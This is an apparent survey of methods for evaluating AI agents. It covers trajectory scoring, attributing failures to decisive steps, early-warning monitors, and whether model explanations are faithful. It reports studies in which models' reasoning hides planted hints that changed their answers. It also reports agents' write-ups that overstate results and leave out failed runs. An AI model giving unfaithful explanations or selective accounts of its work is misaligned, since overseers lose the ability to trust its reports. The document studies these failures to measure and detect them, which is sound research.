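*EgoBench* (2026), a test for agents that also work from video, requires both the reference calls and the correct final state. It allows extra calls, so it would accept the first two runs. It would reject the double refund, but also the last run, which is good. None of the three checks distinguishes that last run from the one that skipped the policy check.

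*TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on environmental data, is more flexible. It lines up the agent's calls with the reference calls and scores the choice of tools, the arguments and the order separately. It can also accept a different tool from the same group. An agent can therefore get partial credit for a different solution, but it still loses marks if its calls have little in common with the reference.

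Another option is to require only the milestones that every good solution should reach. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in more than half of them. An agent can reach these milestones by any route that respects the dependencies between them. However, an unnecessary step becomes a requirement if most of the plans include it.

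Shi and colleagues report that their method separates agents better than a judge that reads the whole trajectory at once. Their measure of the difference between four models' scores rose from 0.027 to 0.050 on one benchmark and from 0.032 to 0.086 on another. But larger differences aren't necessarily more accurate, because a scorer with strong biases could also produce them.

A rubric, which is a list of criteria in ordinary language, could handle the refund example. Under the criterion "Confirms that the order qualifies before issuing a refund", the run that used the combined tool passes and the run that skipped the check fails. But a person or an LLM judge has to apply the rubric, with the inconsistency that Vaghasiya and colleagues found. It therefore makes sense to use state checks for anything that leaves a record, rules about specific calls for the few procedures that matter, and a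 rubric for the rest. A reference path can still show that a task is possible. Banerjee and colleagues run one for each task before including the task, but agents don't have to follow it.

State checks are harder to build for phone apps. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that someone has to write separate rules for each task. In their alternative, CRATE, a model that can read screenshots describes the likely effect of each action, then uses these descriptions and the final screenshot to decide whether the agent completed the task. CRATE agreed with the official rules on 93.0% of 116 runs. Rejecting every run would have given 76.7% agreement, because 89 of them had failed. An earlier model-based judge, SPA-Bench, reached only 74.6% with the same underlying model.

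CRATE infers each action's effect from the screenshot taken before the action. If a tap doesn't register, the description may include a change that never happened, and the final screenshot may not show the mistake. Human labels for each step would help measure how often this happens. AgentProcessBench covers only text-based tools, but *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a newer dataset, CUAStepBench, in which people labeled every step of agents' runs in 177 applications.

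## Finding the step that made an agent fail

A failed run often contains several wrong steps, and labeling each one, as AgentProcessBench does, doesn't show a developer which one to fix. In failure attribution, a person or program is given a failed trajectory and has to name the decisive step, the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Many systems divide the work among agents with different roles, such as a planner, a searcher and a checker, and for these systems the person or program also has to name the agent responsible.

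### What makes a step decisive

The usual definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an error as decisive if correcting that step and letting the run continue would have led to success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

In this invented example, four agents have to report how much a company's sales grew in 2024.

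| Step | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher | Misspells the company's name and finds nothing |
| 2 | Searcher | Fixes the spelling but opens the report for the wrong year |
| 3 | Calculator | Calculates the growth correctly from the wrong figures |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the figures without looking at the source |
| 5 | Planner | Reports the wrong growth rate |

The first error is in step 1, so a judge that names step 1 would be scored as correct under first-error accuracy, even though that error did no harm. Correcting step 2 would have made the run succeed. Correcting step 4 might have too, because the checker would have sent the searcher back, but step 2 comes earlier.

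Some researchers would blame the checker instead. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs by three agent systems. Under the paper's rule, a mistake isn't decisive if a later agent is supposed to catch it, so the decisive step here is step 4. Either answer could help a developer, but a method that follows one rule will score lower on a dataset that follows the other.

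Annotators can disagree even when they use the same rule, because they usually have to imagine how the run would have gone if the step had been correct. Rerunning the agent from the corrected step may not resolve the disagreement, since it might succeed in only six of ten attempts. On TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement before discussion, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement.

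### Who&When and TRAIL

Who&When, a dataset from 2025, contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team of agents ("algorithm-generated"). The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system with fixed roles ("hand-crafted"). The hand-crafted runs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the algorithm-generated runs.

Researchers use three main scores:

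- **Agent accuracy** is the share of runs in which the method names the right agent.
- **Step accuracy** is the share in which it names exactly the right step.
- **Accuracy within a tolerance** also accepts a step that is close to the right one, such as two steps away.

Each step belongs to one agent, so naming the right step also identifies the right agent. Naming the right agent doesn't necessarily identify the right step, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one accuracy can rise without the other. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give an example from the hand-crafted runs. GPT-4o and a simple program that looks for error messages and repetition both had a step accuracy of 17.2%, but the program's agent accuracy was 65.5% and GPT-4o's was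 50.0%. Step accuracy with a tolerance also needs careful interpretation, because accepting answers up to two steps away can cover half of a ten-step run.

The best step accuracy in the original Who&When study was about 25% on the algorithm-generated runs and 9% on the hand-crafted ones. By 2026, a method called RAFFLES, in which language models propose a step and then evaluate the proposal, reached 51.6% and 27.6%. General-purpose models now do nearly as well on the algorithm-generated runs just by reading them. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.2% for GPT-5.5, and between 45.2% and 50.0% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in repeated tests.

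The *TRAIL* dataset (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers every error in a run instead of only the decisive one. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 runs on GAIA questions and SWE-bench issues. Category F1 measures whether a judge reports the right types of error, location accuracy measures whether it finds the right places, and joint accuracy requires both.

In the first tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest joint accuracy, with 18.3% on the GAIA runs and 5.0% on the coding runs. OpenAI's o3 located errors in the GAIA runs almost as well as Gemini (53.5% against 54.6%), but its joint accuracy was only 9.2% because it often found the right place but misidentified the problem. The coding runs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models to process.

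About 42% of TRAIL's errors are formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, and many of these have little effect on the result. Deshpande and colleagues also gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. A judge that scores high on TRAIL is therefore thorough, but it may not be able to tell which error mattered.

### Reading, searching and replaying a run

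The simplest method gives a judge the whole trajectory and asks for the decisive step. The judge can also read one step at a time and stop when it finds the error, or use binary search, repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining steps contains it. Another method has an agent investigate the trajectory with search tools. Chen and colleagues compared these methods on TraceElephant. The judges in this table knew the correct answer to each task.

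| Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| One step at a time | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Agent that searches the log | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Agent that also replays the run | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Binary search probably does badly because one wrong early choice permanently rules out the right step. A judge that stops at the first suspicious step has a related problem, since it picks that step without checking whether the mistake had any consequences.

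Replaying applies the counterfactual definition directly. The agent picks some candidate steps, restarts the system from each one with a change, and checks what happens. Chen and colleagues report a 10% gain in step accuracy, but this is relative to a baseline of 30.3%. The results for the three systems imply that replaying found the right step in only six more of the 220 runs. Replaying also requires a system that can safely restart from the middle of a task.

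#### What agents' inputs add

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and context it received. In the sales example, a developer could see from such a log that the searcher opened the wrong report, but not whether the planner's instructions specified the wrong year. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from the agents' outputs alone.

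TraceElephant includes the inputs and information about each system's design and configuration. Removing both reduced the log-searching agent's step accuracy from 30% to 17% and its agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the benefit to step accuracy. Agent accuracy depends less on the inputs because the agents' roles are often clear from what they write.

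### Training on planted faults

Human labels for decisive steps are scarce, so some developers create failed runs by inserting an error into a run that would otherwise have succeeded. AgenTracer, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on runs made this way and on replays of real failures.

However, planted faults can be much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their words and fragments of words. The program identified the right step in 90.9% of runs in Who&When Pro, a larger dataset with planted faults, but in only 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural failures.

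Some of this gap arises because runs average about 6 steps in Who&When Pro and about 27 in TraceElephant, and because the program had far fewer natural failures to learn from. But the program still scored 86.8% on Who&When Pro after Duan and colleagues removed the task and masked the content words, so it may have learned to recognize planted errors more by how they are written than by what is wrong with them.

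Zhao and colleagues propose five tests for planted faults:

1. The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A simple rule that looks for signs of the editing can't find it.
3. Altered and unaltered runs are otherwise similar.
4. The label doesn't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the fault is real.

Neither of their own two sets of planted faults passed all five, so they don't use either as evidence of how well methods work. In one set, the editing left a mark that a simple rule could detect every time.

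### SOAP: tracing later errors back

The step that looks most suspicious often comes after the one that caused the failure. If an agent clicks the wrong link, the click may look ordinary, while the later error messages and failed attempts to recover stand out. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. They try to correct for it with a two-stage method called SOAP.

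In the first stage, SOAP gives each step a base score. It uses a collection of other failed runs to find the main directions in which an open-weight model's activations vary, and selects a band of these directions. It then runs the trajectory through the model and records the activations at each step. Activations tend to have smaller components in the selected directions at decisive errors than at ordinary steps, so SOAP uses the reciprocal of the average squared component as the base score. An average of 0.5 gives a score of 2, and an average of 0.2 gives a score of 5.

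The second stage passes each later step's score back to the earlier steps which that step draws on. SOAP estimates these links from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a text influences the processing of another.

**Final score** = base score + γ × weighted average of the base scores of later steps

The weights are the attention that each later step pays to the step being scored, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click has a base score of 3, the next step 2, and a failed recovery 4. The next step gives all its attention to the click, while the recovery gives 0.8 to the click and 0.2 to the step in between. With γ = 0.6, the scores become:

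| Step | Base score | Average passed back | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong click | 3 | (1 × 2 + 0.8 × 4) / 1.8 = 2.9 | 4.7 |
| Next step | 2 | (0.2 × 4) / 0.2 = 4 | 4.4 |
| Failed recovery | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |

The wrong click now ranks first instead of the failed recovery. But the second-to-last step receives the last step's full score even if the attention between them is weak, because the weight cancels out when there is only one later step.

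With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP reached a step accuracy of 47.6% on the algorithm-generated runs in Who&When and 34.5% on the hand-crafted ones. ErrorProbe, the best rival method using the same model, scored 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP's tests used only half of each set (63 algorithm-generated runs and 29 hand-crafted ones), so the hand-crafted result is particularly uncertain.

Passing scores back raised the base score's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the algorithm-generated runs but by only 1.2 points on the hand-crafted runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe SOAP as needing no labelled steps for training, but they used labels from a fifth of each dataset to choose γ, the band of directions and other settings.

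### Right answers without reading the run

Naagarajan and Streif raise the more basic problem that a rule that ignores the contents of a run can have high step accuracy. They studied customer-service agents on τ-bench, which judges success by the final state of a database. Most failures were what they call omissions, in which the agent did nothing harmful but stopped too early or passed the customer to a human.

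They define the decisive step as the one that makes the goal unreachable. When the failure is an omission, no step does this, so they label the point at which the agent gave up. This is reasonable because the agent might have succeeded if it had continued, but it puts the label at or near the end of the run regardless of what happened earlier.

In 110 failed retail runs by Llama-3.1-8B, guessing that the last step made the agent fail was right 96% of the time. For airline tasks, this guess was right 88% of the time for the same model and 67% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 of the smaller model's 34 failed airline runs, the agent took only one step, so no other answer was possible.

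Naagarajan and Streif replayed the database changes in 596 failed runs and found that only 66 (11.1%) had a step that put the goal out of reach. On a smaller set of such failures, the best rule for picking that step by its position was right 44% of the time, about the same as random guessing (43%).

#### A score adjusted for position

They propose reporting how far a method beats the best simple rule:

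**Positional lift** = the method's step accuracy − the step accuracy of the best positional rule

The rules always name the first, middle or last step. To be fair to the method, the researchers also choose the best rule on half of the runs and test it on the other half. On the retail runs, the best method that reads the run was right 12% of the time, so its lift is about −85 percentage points.

A method can have a negative lift without misinterpreting the run. On the larger model's airline runs with at least six steps, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases. It apparently selected an early cause, while the label usually marked the end of the run.

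Naagarajan and Streif tested this explanation by telling another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the decisive step of an omission is where the agent gives up.

| Airline runs by | Judge not told | Judge told | Always the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5% | 31% | 67% |

They conclude that most of the judge's error came from using a different definition of "decisive". This holds for the smaller model's runs, but on the larger model's runs the judge was still wrong 69% of the time after being given the convention, so the definition explains only part of the error there.

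#### Which earlier results hold up

The 96% figure doesn't apply to Who&When, where the decisive step tends to come in the first half of the run. Of the three rules, naming the first step works best on the algorithm-generated runs, where it is right 15.9% of the time, and naming the last step works best on the hand-crafted runs, where it is right 12.1% of the time. Naagarajan and Streif found that six of ten published results beat these rules by more than chance could explain. The table shows nine of the ten results. CORRECT compares a run with known patterns of error, and CHIEF has a language model map causes and effects.

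| Method | Algorithm-generated | Beats the rule? | Hand-crafted | Beats the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the original study | 25.4% | unclear | 8.6% | no |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | yes | 17.2% | unclear |
| AgenTracer | 42.9% | yes | 20.7% | unclear |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | yes | 27.6% | yes |
| CHIEF | not listed | | 29.3% | yes |

The original study's results are the most doubtful. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, slightly more often than the study's best method. RAFFLES, GPT-5.5 and SOAP score far higher, so recent methods do get useful information from the runs.

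When Duan and colleagues tested their program on agent systems it hadn't seen in training, it did no better than always naming the last step. The program named the right step in 49.0% of runs overall, compared with 49.4% for always naming the last step. This kind of shortcut works less well on TraceElephant, where the best of the three rules is right in only 8.7% of runs, the same as choosing at random.

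### Catching a failure before the run ends

All these methods analyze a run after it has failed. Stopping a failure requires a warning while the agent is still working, when the log is incomplete and the decisive step may not have happened yet. CatchBench has separate tests for analyzing failed runs, giving warnings during a run, and finding unnecessary permissions before an agent starts.

Early-warning methods use the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a run to estimate whether it will fail. On 376 coding runs from the SWE-Gym collection, a method that uses the run's size and the dependencies between its steps had an AUROC of 0.74 after a quarter of the run and 0.80 at the end. On 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, no method reached an AUROC of 0.70 at any point.

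The coding result is less impressive than it looks because failed runs tended to be shorter, and a more flexible model using only size reached 0.79 after a quarter of the run. A method that receives exactly a quarter of a run can also infer the run's final length, which a real monitor wouldn't know. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show how early an alarm would sound in practice.

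Even a fairly good monitor raises many false alarms when failures are rare. One of Naagarajan and Streif's monitors caught 63% of failed runs while flagging 10% of successful ones. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it would catch about 32 of them and raise 95 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

Detecting a failure also takes less information than explaining it. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated runs in which one component chose the wrong record and a later component updated that record. Given only basic logs of events and their status, five leading models detected nearly every failure (F1 of at least 99.5%) but named the step where it began at most 0.5% of the time. With full logs, they named the right step in 34% to 97% of cases. A company that keeps only basic logs may therefore be unable to find out why an agent failed.

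How early a warning must come depends on the kind of failure. When an agent leaves out a step, it can still reach the goal, so a check at the end of the run can send it back to finish. Only 2.3% of the τ-bench retail failures that Naagarajan and Streif replayed contained a step that put the goal out of reach, so a check at the end can work for nearly all of them. In telecom tasks from a newer version of the benchmark, 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures contained such a step, and a warning would have had to come before it.

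## Whether an explanation is faithful and useful

A log can show where a run went wrong, but users and developers often just ask the model why it gave an answer. Its explanation raises four separate questions:

- **Is it true?** It may be wrong about the problem, like a security report that blames the wrong line of code.
- **Is it complete?** It may leave out something that the result depended on.
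- **Is it faithful?** It may differ from what actually produced the output.
- **Is it useful?** It may or may not help a reader check the answer or predict what the model will do next.

An explanation can be factually true and still be unfaithful. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts and reran models to find the causes of odd behaviour. When they asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's success, and the show was a hit. But it was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

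A faithful explanation can report bad reasoning. Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that returns values from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 responses it gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in 1 of 30. An explanation such as "I guessed the range from the names instead of doing the arithmetic" would therefore be fairly faithful, even though the method it describes is poor.

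An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. One user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, and Qwen3-8B wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. Of the 30 reasoning traces, 27 contained nothing about how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses portrayed a peace-seeking leader. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request, but a reader would not have learned this from the trace.

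### Planting a hint

Nobody could have found these causes by reading the explanations alone, so researchers test faithfulness by changing something and running the model again. In one common test, they add a hint to the question, such as "the correct answer is B". If the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) summarize the early results in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models follow cues in the prompt while writing reasoning that looks independent of them. Lanham and colleagues also found in 2023 that models can settle on an answer before they finish their reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues reported that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases.

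*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer.

| Model | Right without a hint | Right with the wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
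| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The last column comes from a search for phrases such as "the hint suggests", so it may miss subtler mentions. Claude chose the hinted answer about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint, so mentioning it didn't make Claude more careful.

When the hint was correct, none of the models' explanations mentioned it. This omission is less worrying because the correct hint changed only 9% to 14% of the answers. In the other cases, the model would have given the same answer without the hint, so there was no influence to mention.

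A fair test therefore needs both answers that a cue changed and answers that it didn't. Karvonen and colleagues collected 150 of each for every model and type of cue, and asked the model why it had given each answer. In one set, the cue was the user's own opinion on a moral question. The other set used multiple-choice questions with cues such as a professor's opinion. Each cell shows how often the explanation credited the cue, first when the cue had changed the answer and then when it hadn't.

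| Explanation by | User's opinion | Multiple-choice cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% / 1% | 9% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 84% / 82% | 59% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% / 0% | 38% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 61% / 31% | 70% / 29% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B's answers | 100% / 100% | 91% / 36% |

The training used explanations of other odd behaviours, with no examples of planted hints. After training, the small Qwen model mentioned cues that mattered far more often. But its explanations named the cue as a cause almost as often when it had made no difference, so they were still nearly useless for telling whether a cue had mattered. Only the larger model learned to distinguish the two cases to some extent on both sets.

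### Deleting or corrupting a step

Another test removes part of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked three models for up to five reasoning steps per question, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with "[REDACTED]" and asked again. Only 10% to 12% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that most steps were rationalizations.

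However, they removed the phrase from the question, not the step from the reasoning. In their example, a baby has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. With "recurrent bacterial infections" removed, the question still includes his several hospital stays for bacterial infections. A doctor could make the same diagnosis from what remains, and this would not show that the doctor had ignored the infections.

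Removals lowered average accuracy for all three models, so Afolabi and colleagues misread their figures when they also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. For ChatGPT-5, removals made 5% of its 92 right answers wrong and 31% of its 8 wrong answers right, or about 4.6 answers lost and 2.5 gained.

Basu and Chakraborty remove sentences from the reasoning itself. They measure necessity, the share of removals that change the answer, and sufficiency, the share of sentences that lead to the same answer on their own. Their combined score is:

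**Step-level reasoning capacity** = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

| Model and task | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, school mathematics | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, school mathematics | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5, school mathematics | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4, positive or negative reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.000 |

On 486 medical questions, removing a single sentence from Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative.

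Kimi-K2.5's result is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Kimi solved 96% of the mathematics problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 2% when it had to answer directly. It needed the reasoning, even though hardly any single sentence was necessary. Basu and Chakraborty call this case "scaffolding" and infer that the content of the steps doesn't matter.

A simpler explanation is that the model can work out a deleted line from the lines that remain. Suppose it solves the pen problem correctly with "12 × 3 = 36", "25% of 36 is 9" and "36 − 9 = 27". If someone deletes the first line, the second still contains the 36. If they delete the second, the third still contains the 36 and the 9. If they delete the third, only a subtraction is left to do. The answer would probably stay at $27 each time, giving a necessity of 0%, even if the model had used every line.

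The researchers' experiment with film reviews also suggests that repetition matters. When a review contained one clear signal, removing a sentence of reasoning changed three models' answers 3% to 18% of the time. When a review contained conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, it changed them 28% to 35% of the time. A low score can therefore result from an easy question as well as from an unfaithful model.

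#### Editing the question as well

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, corrupted the reasoning of 14 models on medical questions and found that accuracy hardly changed. They point out that the models could still see the question and might have solved it from scratch. The models also did about as well without writing any reasoning, which is stronger evidence that they didn't need it for these questions. They may still have used the reasoning when they did write it.

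The researchers therefore edited the questions too, changing details such as the patient's age or the severity of an illness. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. Their main measure counts cases like this:

**Chain-decoupling rate** = edits after which neither the reasoning mentions the change nor the answer changes ÷ all edits

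The average rate was 72.9% for the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The evidence of unfaithfulness is that the reasoning didn't mention the change, but a doctor might also leave out a patient's new age if it made no difference to the treatment. A low rate doesn't by itself show good reasoning, since Meditron-7B had the lowest rate, 26%, and was also the least accurate model, answering 24% of the questions correctly.

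#### What an unchanged answer means

If the answer stays the same after a step is deleted, the model may have ignored the step, worked it out again or found the same information elsewhere. Deleting several related steps together would rule out some cases where the information is repeated. Replacing a value with a wrong one can be more informative. If someone changes the full price of the pens from $36 to $40 throughout the trace and the model answers $30, it has used the altered value. If it still answers $27, it may have ignored the trace or noticed the error. Phan and colleagues found that models often correct inserted errors silently.

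A changed answer is better evidence that the model used a step, but it doesn't show that the explanation is complete, because the model may also have relied on something it never wrote down.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness in a separate experiment instead of asking graders to score it from the text. It also notes that Afolabi and colleagues' deletion test covers only multiple-choice questions. In a free-text diagnosis, removing evidence might change the order or confidence of the suggestions without changing the top one.

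### Predicting what the model will do

To test simulatability, an observer reads an explanation and predicts the model's answers to new questions, often called counterfactuals. This doesn't require knowing what happened inside the model. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect the same model to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

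**Simulation precision** = new questions on which the observer predicts the model's answer ÷ new questions to which the explanation implies an answer

Suppose the new questions are about sharks, seals, starfish, corals and eagles. The explanation implies nothing about eagles, so only the other four questions count. If the model says that sharks and seals swim but starfish and corals don't, precision is 2/4, or 50%.

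Longer outputs have no single right prediction, so Limpijankit and colleagues divide the explanation into separate points and measure precision, the share of those points that appear in the new output. If a model explains that a news summary needs the main event, a date and a quotation, and its next summary has only the first two, precision is 67%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 81% to 89% on news summaries and 51% to 59% on medical advice. The medical scores are less certain because GPT-4 Turbo also divided the explanations into points, and it did so correctly only 57% of the time.

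High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since the observer might have predicted the answers without it. To check this, the observer predicts first from the original question and answer alone, then again with the explanation.

**Gain** = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If an observer predicts 8 of 10 answers correctly with the explanation and 5 without it, the gain is 30 percentage points. If the observer instead gets 9 right without the explanation, the gain is −10 points, which means the explanation made the predictions less accurate.

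#### People gain more confidence than accuracy

In January 2026, Hong and Roth ran this test with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required some background knowledge. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question rather than giving their own.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy was far too small to justify this increase in confidence, though some of the increase may have come from seeing the question a second time.

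The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that applied directly to the new question, but not when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Some persuasive details misled people. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

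LLM predictors gained much more from the explanations than people did, about 15 percentage points for a strong LLM and 30 for a weak one. On the questions that people also answered, an LLM's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with LLMs are therefore a poor estimate of how much an explanation will help people.

#### Which kinds of explanation help

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared six kinds of explanation, using GPT-5-mini as the predictor. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the explanations came from a separate tool that alters the passage to find which parts affect the answer most. The gains in this table are for predicting the exact answer to another question about the same passage, averaged over the three models.

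| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 13.8 |
| The most influential sentence and words | 8.6 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by an LLM | 2.1 |
| The most influential word | −0.3 |

Fluent rewriting did much worse than simply quoting the sentence. A smooth explanation may therefore be less useful than the evidence it describes.

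The large gain from step-by-step reasoning doesn't mean the reasoning was faithful. Llama-3-8B's reasoning made predictions of Llama's own answers 24.0 points more accurate, but it also made predictions of the other two models' answers 18.2 points more accurate on average. Much of the benefit must therefore come from information about the passage. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may also depend on the task, because in the January study, justifications written after the answer helped LLM predictors slightly more.

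#### Explanations that mislead strong predictors

In August, Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, using tens of thousands of investigations like the ones about the list of shows and the `randomNum` function. Other models then predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change the Qwen model's behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and edits that moved it by 15 points or less served as negative examples.

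Before the training, the explanations did not help the predictors. Afterwards, they helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest less accurate. The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but these were often wrong. For example, if the explanations point to the right prediction 70% of the time, always following them would raise a predictor's accuracy if it would otherwise be 60%, but lower it if it would otherwise be 80%.

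All the predictors were language models, so the result doesn't show how people would respond. Still, it suggests testing an explanation on the kind of reader who will use it.

Training the models to answer yes or no to "Would this edit change your answer?" worked better. Both Qwen models did nearly as well as Opus 4.8, which predicted the effects of the same edits from the transcript. But a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour just as well as Qwen3-8B did. Karvonen and colleagues therefore found no sign that a model has special knowledge of why it behaves as it does.

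### Readers' ratings

Many evaluations just ask readers to rate an explanation. Ratings are the natural way to measure clarity, but readers can judge correctness only if they know the subject. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate, from 1 to 5, three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Clear next steps (laypeople) | Easy to understand (laypeople) |
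|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

The laypeople found the least accurate model the easiest to understand, but they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did on how clearly the replies set out what to do. A 300-token limit on Claude's replies may have lowered its completeness score. The study describes the physicians' ratings as a measure of faithfulness, but physicians can't tell from a reply what caused the model to write it.

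LLM judges can rate far more explanations than people can, but they may not notice the same differences. In *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks*, Andersson and Wang (2026) had 20 students and software developers compare pairs of explanations. Half read explanations of Python code, and the others read explanations of why a software requirement belonged in a certain category. An LLM judge compared the same 12 pairs on the same six criteria.

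The judge agreed with the majority of readers in 19 of 36 comparisons for code and 28 of 36 for requirements. On clarity, the readers preferred one explanation in each of the six code pairs, while the judge rated the two about the same. The judge also gave every pair the same score for helpfulness and never used the "clearly better" options. Its main weakness was therefore missing differences that the readers saw.

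People and the judge agreed on correctness in 11 of 12 comparisons, but in 10 of those both rated the two explanations about the same. One participant said that none of the code explanations were wrong. High agreement on correct explanations doesn't show that either people or the judge would notice an error.

The explanations were also close in meaning, with average cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.92, which shows that similarity is a poor measure of clarity. As with ProofRank, it makes sense to compare clarity only between correct explanations.

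### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent's report on its work includes claims about what it did and why. Readers may have little other evidence if the work took days. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that models' write-ups of their research attempts overstated the results. A well-written report is therefore not enough evidence that an experiment succeeded.

Claims about what a model did are easier to check than claims about why it did it, because the log records the commands and their results. A reviewer can look for the log entry behind each factual claim in the model's report, then go through every experiment in the log to see whether the report leaves any out.

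| Claim in the report | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The new method reached 78% accuracy | One run reached 78% | Supported |
| The result was stable over three runs | The agent made eight runs, and five were below 72% | Selective |
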